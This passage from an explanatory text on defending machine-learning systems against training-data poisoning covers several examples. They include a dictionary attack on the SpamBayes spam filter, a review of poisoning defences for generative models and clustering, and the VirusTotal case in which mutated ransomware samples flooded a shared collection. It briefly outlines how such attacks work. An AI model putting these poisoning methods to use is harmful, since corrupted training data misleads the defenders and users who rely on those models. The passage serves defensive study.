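Mohus and colleagues consider a level-2 detector infeasible in practice because it takes too much computation. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to count, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. A modern computer can handle that many, although 1,000 features also form about 166 million combinations of three. Choosing the features is probably the harder problem. The check doesn't need correct answers for the model's task, but a person or a program must still label which portraits show a hat before hats can be counted. The attacker may choose a feature that nobody has thought to label.

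Even simple counts are useful against crude attacks. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 204 dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A word count would have exposed them without any labels. The researchers note that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

### What the research covers

Few researchers have tested defences against poisoning in unsupervised learning. The review by Mohus and Li covers 86 papers, some of which appear in more than one row of this table:

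| Type of system | Papers | Share that study poisoning | Share that measure success by right and wrong answers | Share that use distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | 42 | 14% | 38% | 19% |
| Autoencoders | 25 | 16% | 56% | 60% |
| Clustering | 10 | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The review also includes a few papers on classifiers that use unsupervised learning and a few on networks that sharpen images. Of the clustering papers, 40% counted the clusters the attack produced, and 30% used a measure designed for the specific attack. Half measured correctness, for instance by comparing the clusters with known labels. Many victims couldn't repeat those measurements on their own data.

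Most of the research was about privacy, especially attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. The most studied defence, differential privacy, limits how much a model reveals about any one record, and researchers used it mainly against these attacks. Of the six papers on poisoning a clustering, at least three described no defence.

Some defences designed for classifiers also failed on models that generate data. One removes neurons that contribute little on clean data, but it didn't remove the behaviour the attacker had planted, and it made the generated samples worse. Another looks for separate groups of clean and poisoned inputs in a network's internal activity, but it struggled to distinguish the two kinds of input.

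The last search was in August 2022, so the review leaves out newer defences. More than half of the papers were unpublished at the time, so the percentages are a rough guide to what researchers had tried.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

In at least one reported case, someone flooded a shared malware collection with altered samples. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and dates it to 2020.

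According to the entry, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived through a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original file into many "mutants". Most of the mutants wouldn't run, but several security vendors still classified them as members of the family.

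According to the entry, the mutants also poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the family, but it gives no affected model, error rate or source. Any damage to the models or distortion of the boundaries between families is therefore best treated as an inference. The rise in reports is better documented, and it would have misled anyone who used the reports to judge how widespread the ransomware was.

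The uploader's identity is unknown, and the entry gives no motive. Under the error-based definition, this was poisoning only if the uploader wanted to cause misclassification. The control-based definition requires malice, which is also uncertain because the uploader may only have been trying out the tool. It is also unclear whether the vendors made a mistake, since a broken copy of a ransomware program is harmless but still comes from that family.

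An accuracy check against the vendors' labels might well have found nothing wrong, because those labels also put the mutants in the family. McAfee's researchers became suspicious when they noticed an unusual number of reports, and they confirmed their suspicion by comparing the files. Neither step required knowing the correct label for any file.

### The case for checking accuracy

Many operators have some labels and should use them. Spam filter users sort their own mail, and antivirus names cover much known malware. Some checks need only partial ground truth. For example, an operator can check whether an anomaly detector stays within a limit on false alarms without knowing which attacks it missed.

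Accuracy checks are also easy to understand and use. Soon after the SpamBayes paper appeared, a contributor to the project's mailing list suggested that Reject On Negative Impact might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that they already did something similar, "just intuitively", when training a filter by hand.

Labels are not always trustworthy. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe attacks that insert small malicious patterns into harmless files so that antivirus engines label them as malware. Platforms such as VirusTotal pass these labels on to people who train malware detectors. A defender who uses the same labels for validation may count a model's predictions as correct when they repeat the engines' mistakes.

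Even so, the error-based definition gives defenders a test they can run. Reject On Negative Impact specifies what to measure, and the experiment on SpamBayes suggested a threshold. The control-based definition provides neither a measure nor a threshold, so defenders who use it have to choose their own tests, such as counting submissions, tracking pairs of features or comparing clusterings.

Defenders also have to decide how large a change is too large. Nelson and colleagues could place their threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 because they knew which emails were attacks. An analyst who clusters unlabelled malware could add bridge points to a copy of old data and see how much the clusters change. But this would calibrate the check only for attacks the analyst had thought to simulate.
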